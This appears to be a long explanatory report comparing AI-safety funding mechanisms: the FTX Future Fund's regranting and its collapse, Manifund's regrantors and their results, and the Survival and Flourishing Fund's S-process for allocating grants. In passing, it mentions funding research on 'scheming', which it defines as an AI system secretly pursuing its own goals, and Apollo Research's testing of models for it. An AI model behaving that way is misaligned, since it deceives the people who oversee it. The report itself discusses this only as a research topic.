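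Other critics thought the fund made grants with hardly any vetting. Beckstead (2022), in *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking*, replied that one staff member screened each typical grant for red flags, a second endorsed it, and someone else gave final approval. Legal, publicity and technical reviews followed where needed. For regrants, the staff concentrated on avoiding harm and largely left the regrantor to judge the merits. They made rough cost-effectiveness estimates for only a minority of grants, usually when they disagreed about a large one. Skipping the estimate is sensible for a $10,000 student grant, but less so for a $5 million grant, even if everyone likes it.

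MathiasKB worried that funders would pick regrantors who shared their blind spots, and compared regrantors to antivirus programs. Two programs that each catch the same 90% of viruses are no better than one, but if their misses are independent, together they catch 99%. The fund had said that its regrantors would not be a "who's who" of effective altruism, and its public application route and partly random selection may have helped avoid shared blind spots. But without a list of names, outsiders could not check how different the regrantors were.

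The money also affected people's standing. A commenter called Tee reported that the backers of established groups were asking what a rejection by the fund implied about the quality of their work. The fund gave no reasons for most rejections, and Beckstead said that writing them would significantly reduce what his team could do that year. Budgets can also strain friendships. Gavin mentioned a former grantmaker who had quit partly because of all the flattery. The staff had seen little drama over who received budgets and attributed this partly to the random selection.

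### What the collapse did to grantees

In early November 2022, CoinDesk reported that FTX's sister company, Alameda Research, held too much of its wealth in a token that FTX had created. FTX ran short of cash within days. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November (Fortune, 2022), and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In their resignation statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The fund's website listed about $160 million in grants, but outsiders could not tell how much of this money the grantees had received.

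Some people had made plans that depended on money they never received. A PhD candidate in the philosophy of computer science, for example, had to leave Cambridge, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*.

Those who did get their money feared they would have to give it back. US bankruptcy law allows a company to reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before its filing, which for FTX meant since mid-August. If the fund paid promptly, most of the regrants in the June update were probably paid before then, but claims over fraudulent transfers can go back further. In February 2023 FTX asked people who had received payments to return them by the end of the month, though it didn't mention the Future Fund directly.

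By April 2023, the lawyer Mark Felger had heard from about a dozen grantees who had received between $100,000 and $2 million. He said in a report carried by MalaysiaNow (2023) that none had received a formal demand, and it was unclear how aggressively FTX would pursue the smaller sums. Some grantees tried to repay the money without waiting to find out, but this could take a long time. The news organisation ProPublica promised in 2022 to return its grant from the Bankman-Fried family's foundation, but didn't reach an agreement to do so until November 2023.

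A few organisations had avoided the problem. Financial Advisor reported that Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after looking into the offer. MITRE, a research organisation, decided not to finalise a $485,000 grant for work on biological weapons.

Other funders helped some of the rest. Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans, and supported affected organisations separately. Nonlinear, a small charity that had received a Future Fund grant, also offered emergency money.

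### Many delegates, one donor

Regranting did not cause these losses, since people whom the staff had chosen directly or through the open call also lost promised money. More than 150 delegates helped decide where the money went, but it all came from one business empire and the fund had no endowment, so delegating the decisions did not spread the financial risk.

After the collapse, some people argued that Bankman-Fried should have put money into an independently controlled endowment. Others replied that creditors would have pursued that money too, because it may have come from fraud. An endowment protects well against a donor honestly losing their fortune, but much less well if the money wasn't theirs to give. Having several unrelated donors helps in both cases.

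The regranting programme left more vulnerable people exposed to the fund's collapse. Many of its grantees were individuals, and a student who has turned down another offer has no reserves to fall back on. Paying small grants in full at the start would have protected many of them from unpaid promises, though not from demands for repayment.

Regrantors evaluated grantees, but nobody was responsible for vetting the donor. In May 2022 Wildeford asked whether it was a mistake to put FTX in the fund's name, since a scandal at the company could hurt effective altruism. Nobody from the fund answered. After FTX collapsed, Habryka, whose team had received a $2 million staff-led grant, wrote that almost everyone he talked to had told him to assume Bankman-Fried lied much more than most people. None of them expected large-scale fraud. Habryka had taken the money anyway, partly because he thought this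 would leave other donors more to spend elsewhere.

### An unfinished test

The staff had planned to review the regrants systematically after the trial ended in October, but they resigned before publishing any results, so the fund left no estimate of its regrantors' hit rate.

A review could have been unusually informative. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, suggested using the randomness in how the fund selected regrantors to find out which kinds of grantmaker make better grants, much as economists study courts that assign judges to cases at random. He also proposed following up applicants the fund narrowly rejected. Someone with the fund's records could still try both, but the collapse disrupted so many projects that the results would be harder to interpret.

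A few regrants have had visible results. One gave $37,500 for AI safety research to Thomas Kwa, who was later first author of METR's 2025 study of how long a task AI models can complete. Another provided up to $250,000 to repeat a well-known survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. These examples are encouraging, but they are among the easiest to remember of the 168 regrants, and Kwa might have done the same work without the grant.

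Through one regrant, the fund invested $1 million in Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction platform, and Alameda received shares in return. The investment led to another regranting programme, Manifund, which Manifold's sister charity launched in 2023. The charity's announcement cited the Future Fund's favourable view of regranting.

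## Manifund's regrantors, 2023 to 2026

Manifund's programme is far smaller than the Future Fund's, but it has lasted longer and almost everything about it is public. By July 2026 its 22 regrantors had given $5.1 million to 201 projects in 331 grants. The dashboard on Manifund's site shows who made each grant, how large it was, and often why it was made, so anyone can compare Manifund's claims with what its regrantors did.

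### From proposal to payment

The 2023 grant that started Timaeus is an example of the process. Jesse Hoogland and his colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for six months of research on developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher with a regranting budget, had mentored Hoogland at MATS. He gave $100,000 and wrote that he believed the team was quite capable of tackling the problem. Three other regrantors then added $43,000, according to Manifund's review of its first year.

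Once a regrantor recommends a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legal, legitimate and in line with the charity's mission. They can veto it for any reason, but Manifund says it will strongly defer to the regrantor, with more scrutiny when regrantors fund their own projects. The money then goes to the grantee's account on the site, where they can withdraw it. At launch, Manifund expected the whole process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation. By 2025 it could pay urgent grants within a week of the recommendation.

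Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund names its regrantors, and this openness helps one grant attract another. In 2024 Gavin Leech asked for at least $8,000 to update his survey of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave him $9,000. Open Philanthropy added $5,000 after someone there learned of the proposal from a Manifund forum post, and other donors gave $12,000 (Richardson 2025, *What makes a good "regrant"?*).

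But regrantors who can read each other's reasons are less independent. Manifund says that two of the other Timaeus donors, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Four donors backing a grant are therefore weaker evidence than four people reaching the same view separately. Projects that need secrecy also have to find funding elsewhere.

### Who gets a budget

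Most of the first year's money came from an anonymous donor, who chose five well-known regrantors and gave them up to $400,000 each. Manifund added eleven more, several of whom had made few if any grants before, and gave them about $50,000 each, mostly from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant.

Manifund was slightly happier with the small regrantors than with those the donor chose, who had excellent credentials but very little time. The donor's choices tended to be less active, except for Hubinger, who made nine grants. Much of their money was still unspent in December. Several then rushed to recommend grants, and Manifund ran out of budget and had to refuse two that it would normally have approved. A commenter with experience at the Long-Term Future Fund had warned at the launch that regrantors might not spend much of their money.

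Manifund's regrantors made 185 grants totaling about $3.1 million across the 2023 and 2024 cycles. For 2025, Manifund raised at least $2.25 million, and 13 regrantors gave away about $2 million between April 2025 and June 2026. Only about 13% of that $2 million went out in the last three months, so they didn't repeat the earlier end-of-cycle rush.

Manifund expects practitioners to spend their first $100,000 in grants better than a professional grantmaker spends their last $100,000, but it also gives other reasons for using practitioners. Manifund (2025) argues that good programme officers are hard to hire because anyone who knows the field well enough could be doing the research instead. A regrantor can do research and make grants. Manifund (2026) adds that a foundation has to recruit, train and manage more staff to grow, whereas a regranting programme can hand out more budgets and enlarge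 the ones that people use well. Manifund also hopes that regranting teaches people to make grants.

These are sensible arguments, though they apply only to regrantors who use their budgets. Three of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 have no grants on the dashboard for that cycle. Manifund also argues that regrantors can mentor grantees in ways busy foundation staff can't, but in its 2023 review it found little contact between regrantors and grantees after the money had gone out.

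The distinction between practitioners and professional grantmakers has also become less clear. In 2025 Manifund mostly avoided professional grantmakers as regrantors. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview Philanthropy, partly because Longview rarely considers grants below $200,000, but he is one of the three with no grants listed. Manifund (2026) is now keen to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and another large funder, Macroscopic, since they too come across grants that are too small or too weird for their employers. If so, a regrantor's freedom to act alone on a small grant may matter more than having a job outside grantmaking.

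### What the 2025 grants paid for

Manifund presents regranting mainly as a way to seed new work. The 2025 cycle, with 146 grants to 88 projects, is a reasonable test.

Half of the 146 grants were for about $6,500 or less, and 110 were for $10,000 or less. Those 110 grants made up about 27% of the money, while the ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 43%. Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 grants, none larger than $20,000. Alexandra Bates made two, of $50,000 each. Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, then a researcher at METR, together gave about 40% of the money.

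Eight projects received $1.11 million, or 56% of the total:

| Project | Amount | Regrantors | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | 5 | Established group researching how to handle superintelligent AI |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | 1 | Early-stage AI safety group in Sydney |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | 4 | Established operator of online forums and a conference venue |
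| Apart Research | $115,000 | 4 | Established training programme for researchers |
| Film on gradual disempowerment | $100,000 | 2 | Feature film by independent filmmakers |
| AI Digest | $97,000 | 4 | Established maker of AI explainers and demonstrations |
| Acausal research | $80,000 | 3 | Research on dealings between agents that cannot affect each other |
| Asterisk fellowship | $70,000 | 2 | Fellowship for people who blog about AI |

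The four established organisations in the table received $712,000. Adding three smaller recipients with a public record, Transluce, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and PIBBSS, brings the total to about $805,000, or 41% of the cycle's money. Manifund's description fits most of the projects, many of which funded students, independent researchers or small events, but it fits the money much less well. Less than 59% went to new work, because some of the remaining money paid for existing software tools and conference travel.

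This is a little awkward for Manifund, because it had told its regrantors that larger funders probably already know about any organisation that has raised $1 million. But an established organisation can still be short of money. Apart's funding was about to end in June 2025 when Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, gave it $100,000. Several of Lightcone's backers wrote that it struggles to get money from the usual sources. If they were right, these grants supplied money that other funders weren't providing, even though the grants didn't start anything new.

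Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, planned to use his budget to support individuals studying *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. But in December 2025 he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone, and noted that this wasn't the kind of grant he had meant to make. Finding an individual worth backing takes work, whereas Lightcone is already well known in the field.

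Regrantors can act alone, but 25 of the 88 projects had money from more than one of them. These 25 received nearly two-thirds of the total and include seven of the eight largest projects. In five of those seven, one regrantor supplied more than half the money, so the shared funding is weaker evidence of consensus than it first appears. A committee might well have funded Forethought, but it seems less likely to have funded the film, which got $97,000 of its $100,000 from one regrantor.

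The best example of seeding in this cycle is probably Lyptus, a new group far from the usual centres of AI safety. Becker alone gave it $150,000, though he wrote that his colleagues' opinions had heavily influenced him.

### Six success stories

In its 2026 appeal, Manifund describes six early successes. It had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank all its past grants in hindsight, and the six are those Claude ranked first to fifth and eighth. These grants total about $741,000, or roughly 15% of everything Manifund's regrantors have given.

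The smallest grant may be the most persuasive. In October 2023 Becker met Rob Long, a leading expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had connections at AI companies and ideas for experiments, but wasn't sure he should even ask a company for a desk and access to its models. Becker thought this was preposterous and gave him $7,200, enough to spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Long might have founded it anyway, but few foundations would look into a grant of $7,200, and he wasn't applying for one.

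Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It began as a game and became a set of tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the inner workings of AI models. Even a close review of the original plan would not have evaluated these tools. Joseph Bloom, who later collaborated with Neuronpedia, received $25,000 from regrantors for six months of independent research. He was a safer choice than Neuronpedia because he already maintained a popular research tool and had a strong recommendation from Nanda. He produced a widely used software library and now leads work on model transparency at AISI.

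ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was running part-time on $35,000 a year when two regrantors gave it about $38,000, its first outside funding. It now has five full-time staff and covered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek well before most Western media did. Becker had noticed that philanthropists, including larger funders, were avoiding China, partly because they lacked expertise and partly for political reasons.

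Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a $190,000 grant that helped fund the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. The money paid consultants to write about 3,600 questions on hazardous knowledge. The benchmark became a standard test for *unlearning*, the removal of such knowledge from AI models. Many researchers use it, which is a better sign of success than later fundraising.

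Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, received the most, $335,000. Apollo was a good organisation to back, but regrantors didn't discover it. It had already raised $2 million from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Manifund admits makes the grant less exciting.

So the regrantors were early in most of these cases, and their money probably changed what Long and ChinaTalk could do. The other 85% of the money is harder to assess. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund's staff, deserves credit for publishing three grants that he thought suited the programme poorly:

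- $200,000 to Epoch AI, a well-funded research organisation, for a confidential benchmark that he worried might speed up AI development.
- $250,000 from Hendrycks to a publication run by his own organisation.
- $100,000 to SaferAI, a French policy group that he feared was growing too fast.

These three grants cost $550,000, nearly as much as the six successes. Richardson mostly objected that a donor could have funded such organisations without a regranting programme, though he didn't call the grants bad. Hendrycks and SaferAI's backer both disagreed with him.

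### How Timaeus came to be worth 53 times as much

The 53-fold return comes from a thought experiment in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), in which donors to a charity own shares in it, as investors own shares in a company. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what it raised. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth about $7.6 million.

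The 20% is a guess, and Manifund thinks it is conservative because about half of Resolution's founders came from Timaeus. Most of the others came from AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution and might account for much of the funder's enthusiasm. The multiple would be 27 if Timaeus deserves 10% of the credit and 133 if it deserves half.

The $160 million is also a maximum. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of it depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Counting only the guaranteed $108 million gives a multiple of 36 and makes the regrantors' stake worth just under $5.2 million, about the same as the whole programme's budget. Manifund's claim that this one grant more than pays for everything else therefore depends on counting money that Resolution might not receive.

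Manifund also ignores dilution. It assumes that a charity sells the same fraction of itself each year, and compares what Timaeus raised in 2023 with what it raised in 2026. That ratio measures growth in the value of the whole charity, but earlier investors own a smaller share of a company each time it issues new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% of itself each year, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of their original stake by the end of 2026. Their return would be about 27-fold, or 18-fold counting only the guaranteed money.

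Most investors would be very happy with even an 18-fold increase. The bigger problem is that a grant doesn't measure what an organisation is worth. An investor who pays too much for a company loses money, and other investors can offer more or refuse to buy. Resolution has a single funder, which will get no money back however good its judgement was. The $160 million is also what the research will cost, so a group that did the same work for half the money would look half as successful.

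The Survival and Flourishing Fund also backed Timaeus early, giving it $455,000 later in 2023, about three times as much as Manifund's regrantors had given. By the same calculation, that grant is now worth $24 million. Manifund's regrantors gave first, and Hoogland is pretty sure that their public support helped him raise the rest. But Richardson thought that Timaeus would probably have found the other money anyway, several months later.

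### Can a few successes justify the rest?

Manifund argues that giving is hits-based, so a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme even if it picked them afterwards. The logic is sound, since a single success worth more than $5.1 million would pay for all the other grants.

But the regrant itself has to have added that much value. If Richardson is right, the regrantors helped Timaeus start earlier, so the benefit is a few months of its work. Those months might be valuable, since a group that starts sooner can be further along when it becomes large. Suppose Resolution spends its $160 million evenly over four years, Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit, and the regrants moved all the work forward by three months. Then the regrants added about $2 million worth of research. That is still an excellent return on $143,000, but it is well under half of what the programme has given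 away.

Comparing Manifund with other funders would be more informative. Early AI safety groups have generally done well since 2023 because the field has had much more money, so someone who picked plausible applicants at random that year might also have funded a few impressive projects. Manifund could list every project its regrantors funded in 2023 and what became of each, along with the same information for another fund that made small grants that year. An outsider could already compile Manifund's half of the comparison from its public records.

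### Donors who choose for themselves

For 2026, Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million, enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. A more ambitious $5 million plan would give 15 proven regrantors $200,000 each and 20 others $50,000 each. Manifund's list of possible recruits includes Hoogland, Long and Bloom, on the theory that people who used an early grant well will know others who could do the same.

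Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to become *self-funded regrantors*. Many of its best regrantors work at AI companies, and some of them now have a lot of money. Self-funded regrantors choose the grants, and Manifund handles the contracts, payments and legal sponsorship that let a charitable donation reach an individual. In a pilot, the AI researcher Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 by the time Manifund published *Find funding fast*.

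Regrantors who give away their own money delegate only the paperwork, which removes the principal-agent problem. But self-funding also gives up the main attraction of regranting, which is that someone who knows a lot but has no money can still decide where some goes. Self-funding works best as an addition to the ordinary budgets. If it replaced them, influence over AI safety funding would shift from people like a college student with an unusual network to well-paid staff at AI companies.

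The Falcon Fund instead gives one delegate a whole fund. Marcus Abramovitch, an early backer of Timaeus, Bloom and Apollo, has run it since April 2026 and takes no salary. It supports animal welfare, especially projects on how advanced AI will affect animals, with grants of $25,000 to $150,000. Manifund promises decisions within a week and payment within three days after that. The fund hoped to raise $2 million by mid-May, but when it renewed its call for proposals in late September, it was offering $500,000 and had made five grants totaling $140,000.

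Three Manifund regrantors, Kidd, Leech and Abramovitch, also reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, a separate project with a $1 million open round in the summer of 2026. The round received 581 applications, of which 143 were screened out. The reviewers endorsed 91, according to Manifund's funder bulletin. The $1 million was enough to fund 33, at an average of about $30,000, more than twice the average regrant in the 2025 cycle.

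At least 58 projects therefore had a reviewer's endorsement but got no money from the round. Three of Manifund's regrantors found more projects they liked than they could fund, just by reading submissions. This contrasts with Manifund's argument in its appeal that AI safety will soon have plenty of money but too few good opportunities, and that regrantors are needed to find them.

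## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to turn the estimates of several recommenders into a list of grants, whereas a Manifund regrantor who likes a project can fund it directly. The fund calls this the *S-process*, short for "simulation process", because everyone involved can see which grants a set of estimates would produce before any money is given out.

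The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It organises applications and their assessment, while donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, supply the money. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from another charity that Tallinn had funded. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI, developed the S-process with Habryka and others.

### What recommenders do

Tallinn draws up a list of people he thinks would make good recommenders, then picks the final group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. In 2021 he wanted varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning members. The group had six recommenders that year and twelve in both 2024 and 2025.

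Recommenders begin by looking through the applications and declaring conflicts of interest. By 2024 they only had to consider applicants who had already received at least $10,000 in a fast grant from one of the fund's speculators. That still left each recommender with well over 100 applications, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025.

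For each applicant, the recommender draws a *marginal value function*, a curve that shows how much one more dollar is worth after the applicant has received a given amount. In 2021 three settings determined the curve: the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money becomes useless, and how the curve bends in between. A straight line means each dollar is worth a little less than the one before. A curve that stays high and then drops suits an applicant who needs nearly the whole sum, such as a researcher asking for a year's salary.

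Only the relative values matter, so a recommender who multiplied every value by ten would recommend the same grants. In 2021 the list also included an imaginary applicant called "hold", which let recommenders show that they would rather save the money for a later round than fund a weak project.

The recommenders then meet three or four times, for about three hours each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) has them choose topics by approval voting, in which each person can vote for as many topics as they like. They change their curves as they learn from each other, and the software recalculates the grants. In 2021 Mowshowitz found that the group came to focus on changes that could affect who got money. The curves become final at the end of the last meeting.

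### How the software divides the money

Each recommender has a budget, and the software cycles through the recommenders, allocating $1,000 from one budget at a time. Each $1,000 goes to the applicant with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curves, given what the applicant has already received from all recommenders.

Suppose a recommender called Ana has $140,000. She values the first dollar to project X at 1.0, falling in a straight line to zero at $200,000. She values the first dollar to project Y at 0.5, falling to zero at $100,000. If X has received x thousand dollars and Y has received y thousand, the next dollar is worth:

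- 1 − x/200 at X
- 0.5 − y/200 at Y

X gets the first $100,000, because until then its next dollar is worth more than 0.5, the value of Y's first dollar. The two projects then split the remaining $40,000 equally, because their values fall at the same rate. X ends up with $120,000 and Y with $20,000, and one more dollar given to either would be worth 0.4.

Now Ben joins Ana, also with $140,000. He thinks X is worthless, agrees with Ana about Y, and values a third project, Z, as highly as she values X. Ana thinks Z is worthless. Despite Ben's low opinion of X, it gets slightly more than before, because he pays for part of Y and Ana can spend more of her money on X.

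The alternative is to pool the $280,000 and average the two sets of curves. The average value of the first dollar is then 0.5 for each of the three projects.

| Project | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Grant under the S-process | Grant if the curves are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 0 | $126,700 | $112,000 |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | $26,700 | $56,000 |
| Z | 0 | 1.0 | $126,700 | $112,000 |

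Averaging doubles the grant to the project that both consider decent and shrinks the grants to those that only one of them loves. The effect is larger in a bigger group. If Ana were one of six recommenders and the other five rated X at zero, the average value of its first dollar would be only 0.17. Any project that all six rated at 0.5 would get money before X, and if there were enough of those projects, X would get nothing. Under the S-process, Ana would still give X at least $120,000.

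This is a *champion rule*, under which one enthusiastic judge is enough for a grant. The fund intends this, and warns in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) that the grants don't represent the group's average opinion.

The rule treats a project that Ben finds useless the same as one he finds dangerous, so it is open to the unilateralist's curse. The main safeguard is persuasion. In 2021 several organisations lost the support of recommenders who had wanted to fund them, after others argued that they were harmful. Mowshowitz thought this wasn't enough protection against projects that most of the group considered very harmful, but he couldn't find a formula that fixed the problem without giving recommenders new reasons to exaggerate.

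Recommenders can gain by being dishonest. Suppose Ana and Ben both want to give a project the $100,000 it needs. If they are honest, each pays $50,000. If Ben pretends the project is worthless, Ana pays for all of it and Ben has another $50,000 for projects that only he likes. Mowshowitz thought his 2021 colleagues tried hard not to use such tactics, but a mild version is difficult to avoid. In 2024 he gave low ratings to programmes that recruit and train people, partly because he expected others to rate them highly.

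### The funder decides last

Tallinn also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much he values sending one more dollar through them. If he valued Ana's first dollar at 1.0, falling to zero at $2 million, and Ben's at 0.5, falling to zero at $1 million, he would split $1.4 million into $1.2 million for Ana and $200,000 for Ben. In 2021 the recommender with the most influence directed about twice as much money as the one with the least.

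Recommenders don't know their budgets in advance, so they have to rate many more applicants than they expect to fund. Habryka told Chen in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that this lets a funder move a slider from zero to several million dollars, watch the list of grants change, and withdraw if the reasoning looks poor. Because the funder decides after the recommenders, they can also look for recommenders who are hiding their favourites in the hope that someone else will pay.

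In 2021 Mowshowitz felt some pressure to guess what Tallinn, the funder, wanted. He was supposed to use his own judgement, but a recommender whose choices differed too much from Tallinn's preferences could expect to get a smaller budget and not be invited back.

Funders can also overrule the result. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million. Another funder in that round, the Future of Life Institute, gave about $1.5 million to four organisations.

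Funders decide the total at the end of a round, so the fund can only estimate it when the round opens. The table shows each year's total across rounds, based on the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the announcement of the 2025 grants.

| Year | Estimate when rounds opened | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 (last quarter) | $1M to $2M | $2.0M |
| 2020 | $3.3M to $4.5M | $5.4M |
| 2021 | $17M to $22M | $19.4M |
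| 2022 | $13M to $18M | $18.1M |
| 2023 | $19M to $31M | $42.3M |
| 2024 | $6M to $19M | $24.0M |
| 2025 | $10M to $20M | $34.9M |

These total about $146 million. The 2023 figure includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded, and the 2024 figure includes $4.1 million from a special round on safety features in computer hardware. The 2026 main round was larger than any year's total in the table.

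The total reached or passed the top of the estimate in every year except 2021. This suggests funders usually liked what they saw, although a rise in Tallinn's wealth would also raise the total.

### Freedom, Fairness and the average recommender

In 2024 the fund split its twelve recommenders into a Main Track of six, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. Mowshowitz, who was on the Freedom Track, says it existed because of a worry that the usual process gave freedom too little weight. All three tracks could fund any eligible applicant, but each held its own discussions, so he could discuss applications with only two other recommenders. He found few applications with a strong case based on freedom. He moved those up his list and otherwise funded whatever seemed best.

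The fund also used a *synthetic mean recommender*, a simulated thirteenth member whose curves are the average of everyone else's. Recommenders may use different scales, with one's 1.0 equal to another's 100, so the fund weights the curves in the average to give each person equal influence. Averaging gives recommenders a reason to rate every applicant with some care, including those they don't expect to fund. Habryka told Chen that an AI recommender has also taken part in every round, but the 2024 and 2025 grant tables list no money from it.

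| | Directed in 2024 | Per recommender | Directed in 2025 | Per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6) | $11.78M | $1.96M | $14.97M | $2.50M |
| Freedom Track (3) | $3.29M | $1.10M | $13.99M | $4.66M |
| Fairness Track (3) | $2.26M | $0.75M | $1.80M | $0.60M |
| Synthetic mean | $1.69M | | $3.58M | |
| Total recommended | $19.01M | | $34.33M | |

The fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but it directed nearly $14 million. That was almost eight times as much per person as the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track's three members, out of twelve people who took part, accounted for about 41% of the money. The effect of a varied panel on the grants therefore depends on how evenly the funder trusts its members.

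Not all of the Freedom Track's money went to work on freedom either. In 2025, applicants could ask to be considered on grounds of freedom, fairness or both. Those who mentioned freedom received $11.8 million in total, so at least $2.2 million of the track's money must have gone to applicants who didn't mention it.

### How often the tracks agreed

The grant tables show which tracks gave money to each project, and so how far the three groups made different choices.

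| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 80 | 88 |
| Funded by one track only | 54 | 33 |
| Funded by two tracks | 20 | 46 |
| Funded by all three tracks | 3 | 9 |
| Funded by the synthetic mean alone | 3 | 0 |
| Share of money going to one-track projects | 52% | 16% |

In 2024, 54 of the 80 projects received funding from only one track: 23 from the Main Track, 22 from Freedom and nine from Fairness. If all three tracks had needed to agree, only three projects would have been funded: FAR AI, the Tarbell Fellowship for journalists, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

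The Fairness Track was the most distinctive, with about 93% of its money going to nine organisations that neither of the other tracks funded. Five of the nine were university groups, at Berkeley, Brown, Cambridge, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt. The panel was chosen for its different outlook, and it does seem to have found different grantees.

But these counts overstate the disagreement. A recommender who likes a project will give it nothing if someone else has already given it enough. MATS, the training programme, got $639,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the others, but this doesn't mean the others thought it was worthless. The tracks also had different instructions, so some of the variety came from the fund's design and might not appear among twelve recommenders with the same brief. The Main Track also has six members, so a project that only it backed may have had several supporters.

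The fall from 54 to 33 is equally hard to interpret. The fund acknowledged that recommenders paid less attention to the boundaries between tracks in 2025. The Freedom Track also had four times as much money, so its members could go further down their lists and reach projects that other tracks liked too. Both changes would increase the overlap even if nobody changed their mind about any project.

Different organisations can also do similar work. About $29 million of the $34 million recommended in 2025 went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The process supported a wide range of AI projects and led to a few grants that most AI safety funders would never consider.

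The three projects that only the synthetic mean funded in 2024 were The Future Society, Pour Demain and Columbia University's History Lab. Together they received $194,000, about 1% of the money. Most of the synthetic mean's other funding topped up projects that already had a champion, so it hardly changed which projects got funded.

### Public objections and matching pledges

Recommenders who think a grant is a mistake can say so publicly. In 2021, the rules originally let any recommender keep a grant off the published list, though the grant would still go ahead. Mowshowitz and others felt that leaving a grant on the list would then look like an endorsement. The group unanimously gave up this right so that the grants would stay public.

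The fund now puts an asterisk beside a grant for each recommender who wants to disown it. In 2024, the Charter Cities Institute's $119,000 grant, which came entirely from the Freedom Track, had two asterisks. In 2025, Zig Zag Technology's grant had one and the grant to the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio had two. Ovelle Bio still received $667,000, including $108,000 from the synthetic mean. Only three of the 168 grants in those two years were marked, so either recommenders rarely object strongly or they are reluctant to criticise each other's choices in public.

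In 2025 the fund began making part of its grants conditional on other donations. Under a *matching pledge*, Tallinn pays an organisation a fixed amount for every dollar it raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The organisation chooses the rate, from $0.25 to $4 per dollar raised. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose the lowest rate for its pledge of up to $696,000, so it has to raise about $2.8 million to collect the full amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of $3 and can collect the full $270,000 by raising $90,000.

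The fund made 29 such pledges, worth $8.8 million, and organisations would have to raise about $15 million to collect the full amount. This could bring new donors into the field. But the software gave a higher rating to applicants who accepted a pledge, to reflect the outside money they would need to raise. An organisation that expects to raise that money anyway can therefore get a higher rating even if the pledge attracts no extra donations.

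### What the process rewards in applicants

After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz published a list of things that would help an applicant get money, most of which he didn't think should help. He advised applicants to ask for a lot of money and have a credible plan for spending it. He also advised them to fit their work into a familiar story about how it does good, and to get to know insiders, though not so closely that a recommender would have to recuse themselves.

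His first piece of advice was to apply. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) had already encouraged readers by noting that the fund accepted a relatively high share of applicants. Applicants who reach the recommenders still have good odds. In 2025, the recommenders considered about 120 proposals and funded 88.

Money was plentiful in 2021. Mowshowitz thought any recommender who controlled the whole $9.6 million would have handed back a substantial part of it. An applicant therefore needed only one recommender who preferred funding it to saving the money, even if other applicants were better. Most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, although the fund has no formal connection to the movement.

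The advantage of asking for a lot came partly from the shape of the curves. Suppose the money runs out when the next dollar is worth half as much as an applicant's first dollar. An applicant that needs $100,000, and whose curve falls in a straight line to zero at that amount, gets $50,000. If it asks for $500,000 and the recommender extends the line to that point, it gets $250,000. Recommenders could bend the curve to compensate, but Mowshowitz didn't think they did so nearly enough.

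By 2024, recommenders could build a curve from several straight pieces. A recommender could place a high value on every dollar up to $100,000 and almost none on any dollar after that, and the applicant would get $100,000 however much it had asked for. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more still helped a little, but much less than before.

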